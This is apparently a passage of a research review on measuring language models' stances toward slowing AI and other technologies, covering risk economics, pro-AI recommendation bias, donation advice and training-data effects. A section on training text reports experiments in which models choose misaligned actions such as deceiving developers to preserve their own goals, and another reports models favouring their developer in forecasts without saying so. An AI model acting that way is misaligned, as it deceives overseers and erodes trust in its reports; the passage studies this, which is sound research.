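| "Safety-first" raises support and "delay" lowers it, by similar amounts for both technologies | An echo of the wording |
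| "Pacing" changes support for AI but not for microbes | An association with the 2026 slowdown debate |
| "Yes" to adopting and "yes" to rejecting | Agreement with the question, and no readable view |

The fourth pattern also needs to be checked in models whose training text ends before September 2026, which should not show it. Allowing "it depends" in one version and asking for a free-text recommendation in another would show whether the yes-or-no format created the preference. Giving the same prompts to a few hundred people would provide a baseline for how much the names affect answers.

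The main risk is that a 90-day wait is too mild. If a model supports it every time, the four names will seem to make no difference, because support can't rise any further and is unlikely to fall. The researcher could lengthen the wait to one year, then five, until the model supports it about half the time, where Huang and Zhang found that models are easiest to sway.

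## Whether the separate answers form one position

A model can answer each question about technology consistently and still give answers that conflict with one another. For example, it might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent but reject any delay, or support slowing AI but also support every other risky invention. Such answers often seem contradictory only because a premise is missing. To find out whether a model has one position, a researcher has to work out which premises would reconcile its answers, then ask the model about them.

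### Stated risk and stated policy

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) uses standard economic tools to weigh growth against extinction risk. One input is the value of staying alive. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The other input is the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

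Consider a one-off gamble in which AI either multiplies everyone's consumption by ten for good or ends humanity. Restraint removes the risk but gives up the gain. If today's consumption counts as 1 and death counts as 0, Jones's formula for the value of a year lived at consumption *c* becomes

u(*c*) = 6 + (*c*^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

or 6 + ln *c* when γ is 1. A year at today's consumption is worth 6 whatever γ is. If *p* is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × u(10) is more than 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/u(10). Jones doesn't work through this particular gamble, but the formulas give these figures:

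| γ | u(10) | Highest acceptable risk for ten times the consumption | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 8.30 | 28% | Anything short of certainty |
| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.50 | 8% | 8% |

So a model that gives the median estimate in Kauk's survey, 10 percent, could take or refuse this gamble without contradicting itself. At that level of risk, the gamble breaks even when γ is about 2.4. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses values from 0.7 to 2 and says they comfortably cover the reasonable estimates. As γ rises across that range, the highest acceptable risk falls from 36 to 13 percent, staying above 10. On fairly ordinary economic assumptions, then, a model that estimates 10 percent and wants to give up the gain permanently needs some further reason.

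The calculation can also be run in reverse, to estimate a model's γ from its choices about AI. Gundlach found that some models would pause AI even if it meant giving up extremely high growth. If such a model put the risk at 10 percent and no amount of growth could change its answer, its choices would imply a γ of at least 2.5. Researchers could compare that figure with the γ implied by the model's choices between ordinary bets. Mikaelson and colleagues found that recent models tend to value a small gamble at its average payout, which corresponds to a γ of 0. In the extinction gamble, a γ of 0 would make a 60 percent risk acceptable. But a bet for 20 tokens is probably a poor guide to choices about all of humanity's consumption, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask more questions but wouldn't prove that the model is incoherent.

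Jones's fuller model makes the risk less worth taking, because in it the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year without AI, so society gives up less by holding back. Society faces the risk once, when it adopts the technology. The table shows the highest acceptable risk under three assumptions about what AI delivers if it goes well.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
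|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than unlimited wealth, because extra years of life keep their value while extra consumption soon adds little. With γ at 2, a 10 percent risk is twice the limit if AI only makes people rich, but about a third of the limit if it also doubles life expectancy. Two models could therefore agree about the danger and about ethics and still recommend opposite policies if only one expects the cures that Amodei predicts. A survey of models' views on speed should ask what they expect AI to do to death rates, as well as how dangerous they think it is.

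These limits may be too high, because Jones counts a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people think the chance of extinction is worse. The limits also aren't quite comparable with Kauk's 10 percent, which covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

### When a delay removes only part of the risk

In the one-off gamble, restraint makes people perfectly safe. If restraint instead leaves a 5 percent chance of extinction, perhaps because some developers ignore it, the highest acceptable risks rise from 28, 13 and 8 percent to about 31, 17 and 12 percent. A model that puts the risk of going ahead at 10 percent should then take the gamble at all three values of γ.

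A delay also differs from a permanent halt because it postpones the gain instead of giving it up. Suppose the delay lasts ten years, the risk is 10 percent if AI arrives now, and each year counts about 2 percent less than the one before, as in Jones's baseline. The delay is then worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 6 percent when γ is 1, or below about 9 percent when γ is 2. As in Denkenberger's simpler calculation, the answer depends on the risk after the delay as well as the risk now.

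Even people who know these models well can miscalculate the best length of a pause. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (TomHoulden, 2024) extended Jones's analysis and calculated optimal pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code and said that some of the optimal pauses were longer than zero in the corrected version.

Restraint could also prolong the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that standing still isn't safe if some existing technologies already threaten civilisation. In their simplest model, each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. They multiply this risk by the number of years society spends at that level, then add the results across levels to get a total, *H*. The chance of an eventual catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

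If a dangerous period has a yearly risk of 0.2 percent and society takes 100 years to invent its way out, *H* is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. At twice the speed, the period lasts 50 years and the chance falls to just under 10 percent. If society stops inventing and remains in the period for 1,000 years, the chance is 86 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the point with the example of a world returned to 1924. Its yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

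Wealth strengthens this argument for speed. As people get richer, they lose less by giving up some consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

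Someone who accepts all this can still want to slow AI. The argument is about speeding up everything at once, including protective technologies. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety improves over time at a pace that new technology can't change, and speeding up technology without safety reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. The argument also assumes that the danger comes from living with a technology. If the danger comes from developing it, as with one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, developing it sooner doesn't make it safer, and never developing it avoids the risk. Scher and colleagues see superintelligence roughly this way. A model could consistently want faster progress in general and a halt to frontier AI. Its position would be harder to defend if it supported the halt because standing still is safe, but elsewhere warned that existing weapons could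 end civilisation.

People can also choose a pace between a halt and full speed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing a company that may know more than the regulator does and may bear too little of the harm or capture too much of the gain. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is good or bad. People can learn by scaling it up, which is irreversible, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to replace later. The result still holds if people can also use the wait to develop defences.

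GPT-5.6 Sol's answer to the Korean newspaper was that developers should slow down if a model's abilities clearly exceed human control. This resembles an adaptive speed limit, but to work as one, it would have to specify which evidence should raise or lower the limit and how much people learn by waiting. Amodei's claim that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little amounts to saying that, at the time, they could learn mainly by doing.

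Giving future generations more weight doesn't settle the matter either. In Jones's model, with γ at 2, caring much more about the distant future cuts the highest acceptable extinction risk in exchange for unlimited consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91 percent, because a growing number of future people would all live longer. Few people would accept that risk for longer lives, so the result is probably a better argument against adding up welfare this way than for taking the risk.

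These limits help explain why most models in Opper's role-playing vote chose to continue despite a 1 percent chance of disaster, since 1 percent is below every limit in both tables above. The small Gemini model's vote to stop permanently could also be reasonable. Even for unlimited consumption, Jones's limit is 0.9 percent, below the 1 percent risk in the vote, when γ is 3, the future counts heavily and AI doesn't reduce death rates.

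### Caution about AI and optimism elsewhere

A model might be cautious about AI and relaxed about other technologies. Testing this would require asking the same model the same question about several technologies, and the available studies don't come close to doing that.

The World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries, includes the statements that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable, and that people depend too much on science and not enough on faith. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) put these statements to ten models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models. It asked how someone from a given country would answer, so the results show the models' predictions of public opinion rather than their own answers.

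On the science statements, the models' typical answer matched people's typical answer 36 percent of the time in five ethnically diverse countries and 48 percent of the time in five more homogeneous ones. This test is strict, because an answer only one point away on the ten-point scale counts as a mismatch. The models also agreed with one another more than people did. A single shared pattern accounted for 15 to 20 percentage points more of the agreement among models than among people. If the same were true of questions about the pace of technology, a company that used models to simulate public opinion would underestimate how much the public disagrees. Prompt wording is another problem with this survey. *The Generation Gap* (2024) found that 56.3 percent of the survey's questions got inconsistent answers across eight prompts.

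Evidence on particular technologies is thinner. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties. One statement was about nuclear power. All the models leaned towards left-wing parties, and larger models leaned further. But the match with each party is an average over all the statements, so it can't show a model's view of nuclear power. Inferring that view from the party match would assume that the model's answers form one position, which is what the researcher wants to find out.

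Röttger and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. The five issues that GPT-4o-mini wrote about most neutrally included both "the ethics of genetic engineering" and "the societal impact of AI", so the model did not obviously single out AI. None of these studies used matching wording to ask current models for their own views on AI, gene editing, automation, nuclear power, engineered crops, climate intervention and risky virus research.

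If a language model did single out AI, a principle might justify it. Jones's simplest model implies that any technology with small effects should go ahead if the percentage gain in consumption is more than six times the percentage chance of extinction. An engineered crop that raises consumption by 1 percent passes if its chance of causing extinction is below one in 600, which seems easy for a crop. If experiments to make viruses more transmissible would raise consumption by 0.01 percent, through better vaccines, their chance of causing extinction would have to be below one in 60,000, and it is much less obvious that they meet that limit. A language model that applied this rule could be stricter about virus research than about AI, even if it thought AI far more dangerous, because the expected gains from AI are so much larger.

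People often reason from simpler principles, and these make different predictions. Some of the entries below are debatable.

| Technology | Slow what could kill everyone | Slow what nobody can undo | Slow what is new and unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Experiments that make viruses more transmissible | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | Unclear | Unclear | Slow |
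| Editing genes that children inherit | Go ahead | Slow | Slow |
| Engineered crops | Go ahead | Unclear | Go ahead |
| Nuclear power | Go ahead | Unclear | Go ahead |

The most useful comparison is between AI and virus experiments, because all three principles treat them alike. If a model's answers support slowing AI but also support the virus experiments, the principles don't explain the difference, though a much lower estimate of the risk from viruses could. Inherited gene editing helps separate the principles. Answers that support slowing AI but not gene editing may reflect a concern mainly with extinction, while answers that support slowing both may reflect an objection to irreversible or unproved technology. Optimism about nuclear power and engineered crops is compatible with caution about AI under at least two of the principles, so that combination alone is not evidence of bias.

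### What support for differential development commits a model to

Almost everyone wants safety research to speed up, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended to the Korean newspaper. A model's support for differential technology development is informative only if the model also names what to slow, accepts a downside, and answers the objection that safety research can make AI more capable.

It is easiest to say what to slow when the dangerous and protective technologies are clearly different. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research would. But the two are not always distinct. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought invention and development "hardly separable from underlying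 scientific inquiry". It still says that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

Speeding up or slowing down AI is partly a choice about how to use chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and making it safer. The chips for "more safety research" could come from serving customers, which would leave capability research running at full speed, or from capability research, which would slow progress toward more capable AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer, which would slow only careless releases, doesn't settle where the chips should come from.

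Gan's scenario shows how much time safety work might take. It uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of AI if development runs at full speed for 18 months. A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk at around 1 percent and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without protection, the final system would have a monthly risk about 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve the risk almost six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory does nothing else, so the safety work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

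One policy in Gan's model first puts all computing power into safety, then develops AI along the original path after a delay. Because the laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, the laboratory can follow that path later with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity at which this policy meets both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose all AI services for two years, and 13 percent of the services' value over five. At the assumed productivity, a version with a smaller loss needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years. These numbers depend on a forecasting group's opinions, but a researcher could use them to ask a language model a much more specific question than "Do you support safety research?" The researcher could ask whether it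 would accept two years without AI services to cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and then vary the loss until the answer changes.

The objection about capabilities is harder to quantify. The usual example is training on human ratings, which safety researchers helped develop to make models do what people want. This training also made the models useful enough to sell, which drew more money into building stronger ones. Gan's model leaves out this effect, so its figures are too optimistic if the objection is right.

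Suppose the safety research needed to protect against a dangerous system takes 12 months, and the system is 18 months away. If each month of that research brings the system forward by half a month, both are ready at month 12. If it brings the system forward by a whole month, the system arrives at month 9, before the research is finished. In that case, speeding up safety research is not enough unless someone also slows capability research. A supporter of differential development can reply that some safety work, such as testing for dangerous abilities, helps capabilities very little, or that a limit on capability research should accompany the rest of the safety work. Either reply adds a commitment that others could dispute.

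The table suggests how a researcher might score a model's answers.

| Question | An answer with little content | An answer with content |
|---|---|---|
| What should slow down? | Irresponsible development | Training runs above a stated size, or the use of new models in AI research |
| What would you give up for this? | Nothing, because safety and progress go together | A delay of stated length, or a stated loss of services |
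| What if safety research makes AI more capable? | The two must be in balance | Named research that helps capabilities little, or a matching limit on capability research |

A researcher who asks all three questions in one prompt reveals what a complete answer should contain, and almost any capable model can then supply one. It would be better to start with an open question about policy, record whether the model mentions a target and a drawback unprompted, and only then ask for whatever is missing.

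## Whether stated positions show up in advice and choices

A model can call for caution about AI in one conversation and recommend it in another. GPT-5.6 Sol told the Korean newspaper that developers should slow down if a model's abilities clearly exceed human control. When researchers asked a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for the best things to study, work in, invest in or build a company around, it included AI in 85 percent of its lists, nearly always in first place.

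These answers don't have to conflict. Caution about AI is a judgement about what companies and governments should do, while a student who asks what to study wants to know what will benefit them personally. Training may also affect the two answers differently. Developers train models to be careful with contested political questions. A question about a pause looks like one of these, whereas a question about promising careers looks like a request for information and doesn't prompt the model to consider risks to humanity.

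### How often models recommend AI

The figure for GPT-5.6 Terra comes from *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), which ran three experiments on the same 11 models. Seven were open and four were closed, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None could search the web, and the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where they could.

In the first experiment, the models answered 20 questions that asked for a top-five list, such as "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?" Each question had five wordings, for a total of 100 requests. A list counted as including AI if any item named AI, machine learning or a similar term.

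| Subject | Lists that include AI | Average position of AI when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investments | 41% | 1.32 |
| All four | 75% | 1.23 |

The share ranged from 57 percent for IBM's Granite 4.1 to 86 percent for Google's Gemma 4. AI is prominent in the models' recommendations, but these results can't show bias, because there is no correct figure for how often AI should appear. The prompts' wording probably raised the share. Every prompt asked for the best or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other research in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. Ten of the 25 startup prompts asked for software ideas, where AI is an obvious answer. An AI booking tool for dentists also counts the same as a company that builds frontier models, though only the second has much to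 do with how fast AI advances.

### Estimates that researchers can check

In their second experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues tested the models for bias by comparing their salary estimates with US government records of applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. They matched 1,002 jobs with AI titles to 1,002 other jobs in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0 percent for the AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

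The matched jobs could still differ in other ways, so the researchers also swapped titles within 495 pairs. Each model estimated the salary for the same job under the AI title and the other title. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2 percent, but in the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7 percent more than their counterparts. The models therefore overstated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7 percent (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

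However, the wage in these records is a doubtful standard. It is the "prevailing wage", the going rate for an occupation, area and level of experience, and employers may pay more. Two jobs that match on all three will have similar prevailing wages even if one employer pays a large premium for AI skills. The models had to estimate the salary, so a model that correctly included such a premium would look biased. The swap shows that an AI title raises the estimate, but not whether 10 percent is too much.

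The third experiment has a firmer standard, the number of degrees and other credentials that American colleges awarded from 2022 to 2024. It compares 304 yearly records from AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring fields, such as computer science and cybersecurity, at similar institutions. The models received the previous year's total, where there was one, and estimated the current year's. Trabelsi and colleagues scored each estimate by the logarithm of

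(1 + estimated awards) / (1 + actual awards)

After adjustment, this ratio was 28 percent higher for AI programmes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 46 percent. General enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain the result, since both groups are in computing. This is the paper's best evidence of bias, although the numbers of degrees involved may be small. About a third of the records show no awards, and for those, estimating one degree instead of none doubles the ratio. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the difference fell to 15 percent, so new programmes may account for much of the original difference.

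### Expecting AI to grow and wanting it to

A model's tendency to overrate AI jobs and degrees may reflect high expectations of AI rather than support for faster development. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy has a reason to buy AI shares and also a reason to fear AI. Scher and colleagues, for example, want a halt because they expect AI to become extremely capable. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped has little reason to recommend either an AI career or a pause. Recommendations of AI therefore help distinguish high expectations from low ones, but people with either can support or oppose a slowdown.

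The results of Trabelsi and colleagues are consistent with a model that simply overestimates demand for AI. But forecasts can also reflect what a model favours. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would pop within five years, using prompts in which the user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

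Some models may have taken the question to be about the company named, which would justify different answers. A second test made this reading less likely. Models saw a post arguing that language models won't lead to AGI, with one company tagged at the end, and estimated how likely it was that any company would reach AGI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tag was Anthropic's, and their reasoning mostly didn't mention the tag's influence. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the comparison between developers may be unfair to Anthropic. The bias they found favours a company rather than faster AI, but it means that a model's forecast about AI may not depend on evidence alone.

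A better test of whether a model favours faster AI would control for demand. A user could describe two job offers with equal pay and security that interest them equally. One job would be making frontier models more capable, and the other would be testing them for dangerous abilities. A model that only forecasts demand would have no reason to prefer either job, while one that favours acceleration should tend to pick the first and one that favours restraint should tend to pick the second. Researchers have apparently not tried this, or compared the same model's career advice with its stated view on how fast AI should advance.

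### When preferences predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, compared models' stated preferences with their advice about donations. Five frontier models from two unnamed companies chose which they preferred in every pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two entities to support. The ranking from the advice almost matched the ranking from the stated preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice when they ranked the entities low.

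"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, so a close match is not very surprising. The prompt for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own preferences. In a revised version, Slama and colleagues simulated users whose priorities agreed or conflicted with the model's, and the advice still followed the model's preferences. People may not act on such advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no detectable difference in average donations between people advised by a model, people advised by a person and people given no advice.

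Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed tasks. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for an entity, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. The differences were under 1 percentage point. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that involved software tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

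Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when the reward is an outcome they prefer. They first ranked outcomes, including government policies, for each of seven models using the pairwise method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The work was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. Judges who couldn't see the reward preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The test could detect differences in quality, because urging the model to try hard produced the better piece 77 percent of the time.

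Neither paper is about the speed of technology. If their findings carry over, a model that prefers a pause would tend to recommend one when a user leaves the choice to it, but would write an equally good business plan for an AI startup. Projects the model considers harmful may be an exception. When Zhou and Ackerman promised to fund something plainly harmful, the models did worse work, winning only 41 percent of comparisons with work done for no stated reward.

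A model's choices sometimes contradict its stated views. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports tests from mid-2024 in which eight models rated their trust in human experts and in algorithms from 1 to 100 across 27 tasks. On average, every model rated the experts higher, by 5 to 31 points. The models then saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and bet $100 on one of the two. One of the two had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Most models bet on the algorithm too often, in many cases when it had the worse record.

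The researchers repeated both tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average gap in trust had almost disappeared, the models rated algorithms above experts more often than before, and their bets mostly followed the record. The combination of cautious statements and choices that favour machines may therefore have been limited to older models, at least in this setting.

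### Preferences about sources and personal risks

People also ask models to find and summarise what others have written about AI, and a model can favour one side by favouring certain publishers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets named as the source, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets, and the larger models had stronger preferences. Asking the models to compare the outlets directly did not reliably predict these choices, because the agreement between the direct rankings and those based on the story choices varied widely.

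Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the paper was about health, but only 19 percent when it was about computer vision. Others are harder to defend. In a test with real articles from AllSides, a site that shows left, centre and right coverage side by side, the models' choices depended more on the outlet than on the content. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly didn't work.

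Khan and colleagues tested mainly small models and did not study AI policy. If current models behave the same way, a briefing on a proposed pause could lean towards whichever side publishes in outlets the model favours, even if the model has no preference about the pause. A researcher could check this by giving a model the same article twice, attributed once to a safety campaign and once to an investment firm.

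Advice about users' own lives is weaker evidence of what models believe about technology. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from an existing dataset of Reddit posts, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o identified the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these into four broad values. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose between the options, and the researchers calculated how often each value won against the other three. In all three models, "Exploration & Growth" won significantly more often than "Security & Stability", and "Benevolence & Connection" won least often.

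"Growth" here means a person's own development, not economic or technical growth, so this preference may not reflect a general taste for novelty that would extend to AI. A user who leaves a safe job takes a risk that falls mostly on one household and can often find another job later, while supporters of a pause object to AI because its risks fall on everyone and may be irreversible. A model could therefore encourage users to change careers and still consistently support a halt to frontier AI. Chen and colleagues also compared the values with one another rather than with the advice people would give, so the models may be no more adventurous than Reddit's users.

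### A regulation game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) came closer to AI policy by having models play a game about it. Three copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large (both now old), took the roles of a user who decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer who decides whether to follow safety rules, and a regulator who decides whether to enforce them. The table gives the payoffs in one version of the game when the user adopts the system and enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff only slightly.

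| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Doesn't comply | Enforces | −0.4 or 0.8 | 2.5 | 3 plus a bonus |
| Doesn't comply | Doesn't enforce | −0.4 or 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers varied how dangerous an unsafe system is, which affects the user's payoff from adopting it. They also varied the regulator's bonus for catching an unsafe developer. If the user doesn't adopt the system, nobody gains anything, but a developer who complied and a regulator who enforced still take a loss.

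With these payoffs, the developer's choice shows what the player expects the others to do, or how well it calculates, more than what it thinks of regulation. Complying always lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5. Not complying lowers it by 1.5, but only if the user adopts the system and the regulator enforces the rules. A developer who wants the highest payoff should therefore comply whenever the chance of both is above one in three. Whatever the player thinks of regulation, it should comply if that chance is 40 percent and break the rules if it is 30 percent.

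The results also depended heavily on the model and the version of the game. In another version, users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. In single games, this option made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant, but had the opposite effect on Mistral Large's. Over ten rounds without this option, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players fell at first and then recovered. When the researchers gave players personalities, such as a strict regulator who requires verification before a system's release, the most common outcome for both models was that nobody trusted, complied or enforced.

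Buscemi and colleagues suggest that distrust of regulators in the training data may have influenced the play, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. Other research gives another reason for caution. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from separate elicitation tasks and used them to predict play in the final round of several games, when players no longer need to plan ahead. The predictions differed from the actual play, most consistently in the payoff a model obtained for itself.

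The regulation game doesn't include speed either. Complying lowers the developer's score by half a point but doesn't delay the release, so a player can't choose between a fast release and a slow one. A more relevant game would let the developer choose a release date and make waiting gradually less profitable. A model that kept choosing the later date after waiting had stopped being profitable would be showing something closer to a preference for restraint, provided that its role in the game didn't already call for caution.

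## Where the positions come from

Developers can push a model toward a position through the text they train it on, the answers they reward afterwards and the rules they write for contested questions. Governments also set rules. Nobody seems to have traced how a model's views on the pace of technology form through these stages, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other traits.

### Training text about AI

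In Kauk's survey, 18 percent of explanations mention experts, polls or forecasters, but this gives only a rough idea of how many models rely on published opinion. The true share may be higher, because the explanations were short and Kauk didn't analyse the reasoning that came before them, or lower, because a model can cite a survey to support a number it reached in some other way. To settle this, researchers would have to change the training text and see whether the answers change.

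Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. In each of 4,174 scenarios, such as designing its own successor, each version chose between an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

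| Training text | Scenarios drawn from articles | Scenarios drawn from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1 percent of the text and described situations like those in the article scenarios. None matched the textbook scenarios, so the drop from 40 to 6 percent on those suggests that the model learned a general expectation about how AI assistants behave. Much of the effect remained after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the version trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version trained with the favourable documents. But the version trained with documents about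 misbehaving AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, so whether the added documents show AIs behaving well or badly doesn't reliably predict how the finished model will behave.

These scenarios test how a model acts in the role of an AI, not its position on what companies should do. Warnings about dangerous AI could make a model more likely to play a dangerous AI while also teaching it the arguments for a pause.

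OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found a much weaker effect in a test closer to how companies train current models. Researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 230,000 of the favourable documents, another on 230,000 of the unfavourable ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. The copies still differed a little on the original multiple-choice scenarios. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on favourable and unfavourable documents mostly scored similarly, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three scored about the same. The effect may have been weaker partly because the documents came to 340 million tokens, compared with 5.5 billion in the earlier experiment. The reasoning training probably also weakened it, since Tice and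 colleagues got most of their effect from documents added only in the last tenth of training.

Training documents can also determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents about an assistant's taste in cheese. One set attributed the taste to a liking for affordable things, and the other to an attachment to American culture. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

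Developers train models to handle dangerous requests carefully, and a model could generalise from those examples to "I should be careful" or to "society should develop dangerous technology more slowly". Post-training examples alone may not determine which lesson the model draws. A model that had read many essays by supporters of a pause might be more likely to draw the broader one, although no experiment has tested this.

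What a model learns from documents can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping company whose dispatcher either follows a charter of fair rules or picks the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice cost more, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent.

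In conversation, however, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often. A model that calls for caution about AI but keeps recommending AI startups may have learned its stated view from documents, while a small number of post-training examples shaped its advice. The dispatcher experiment shows only that such a split can arise.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) is probably the closest template for an experiment on models' views about technological speed. Researchers trained a model on text promoting compassion for animals, then on conversations unrelated to animals, to see whether the later training removed that value. The same design would work with essays for and against a slowdown.

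### A preference traced through post-training

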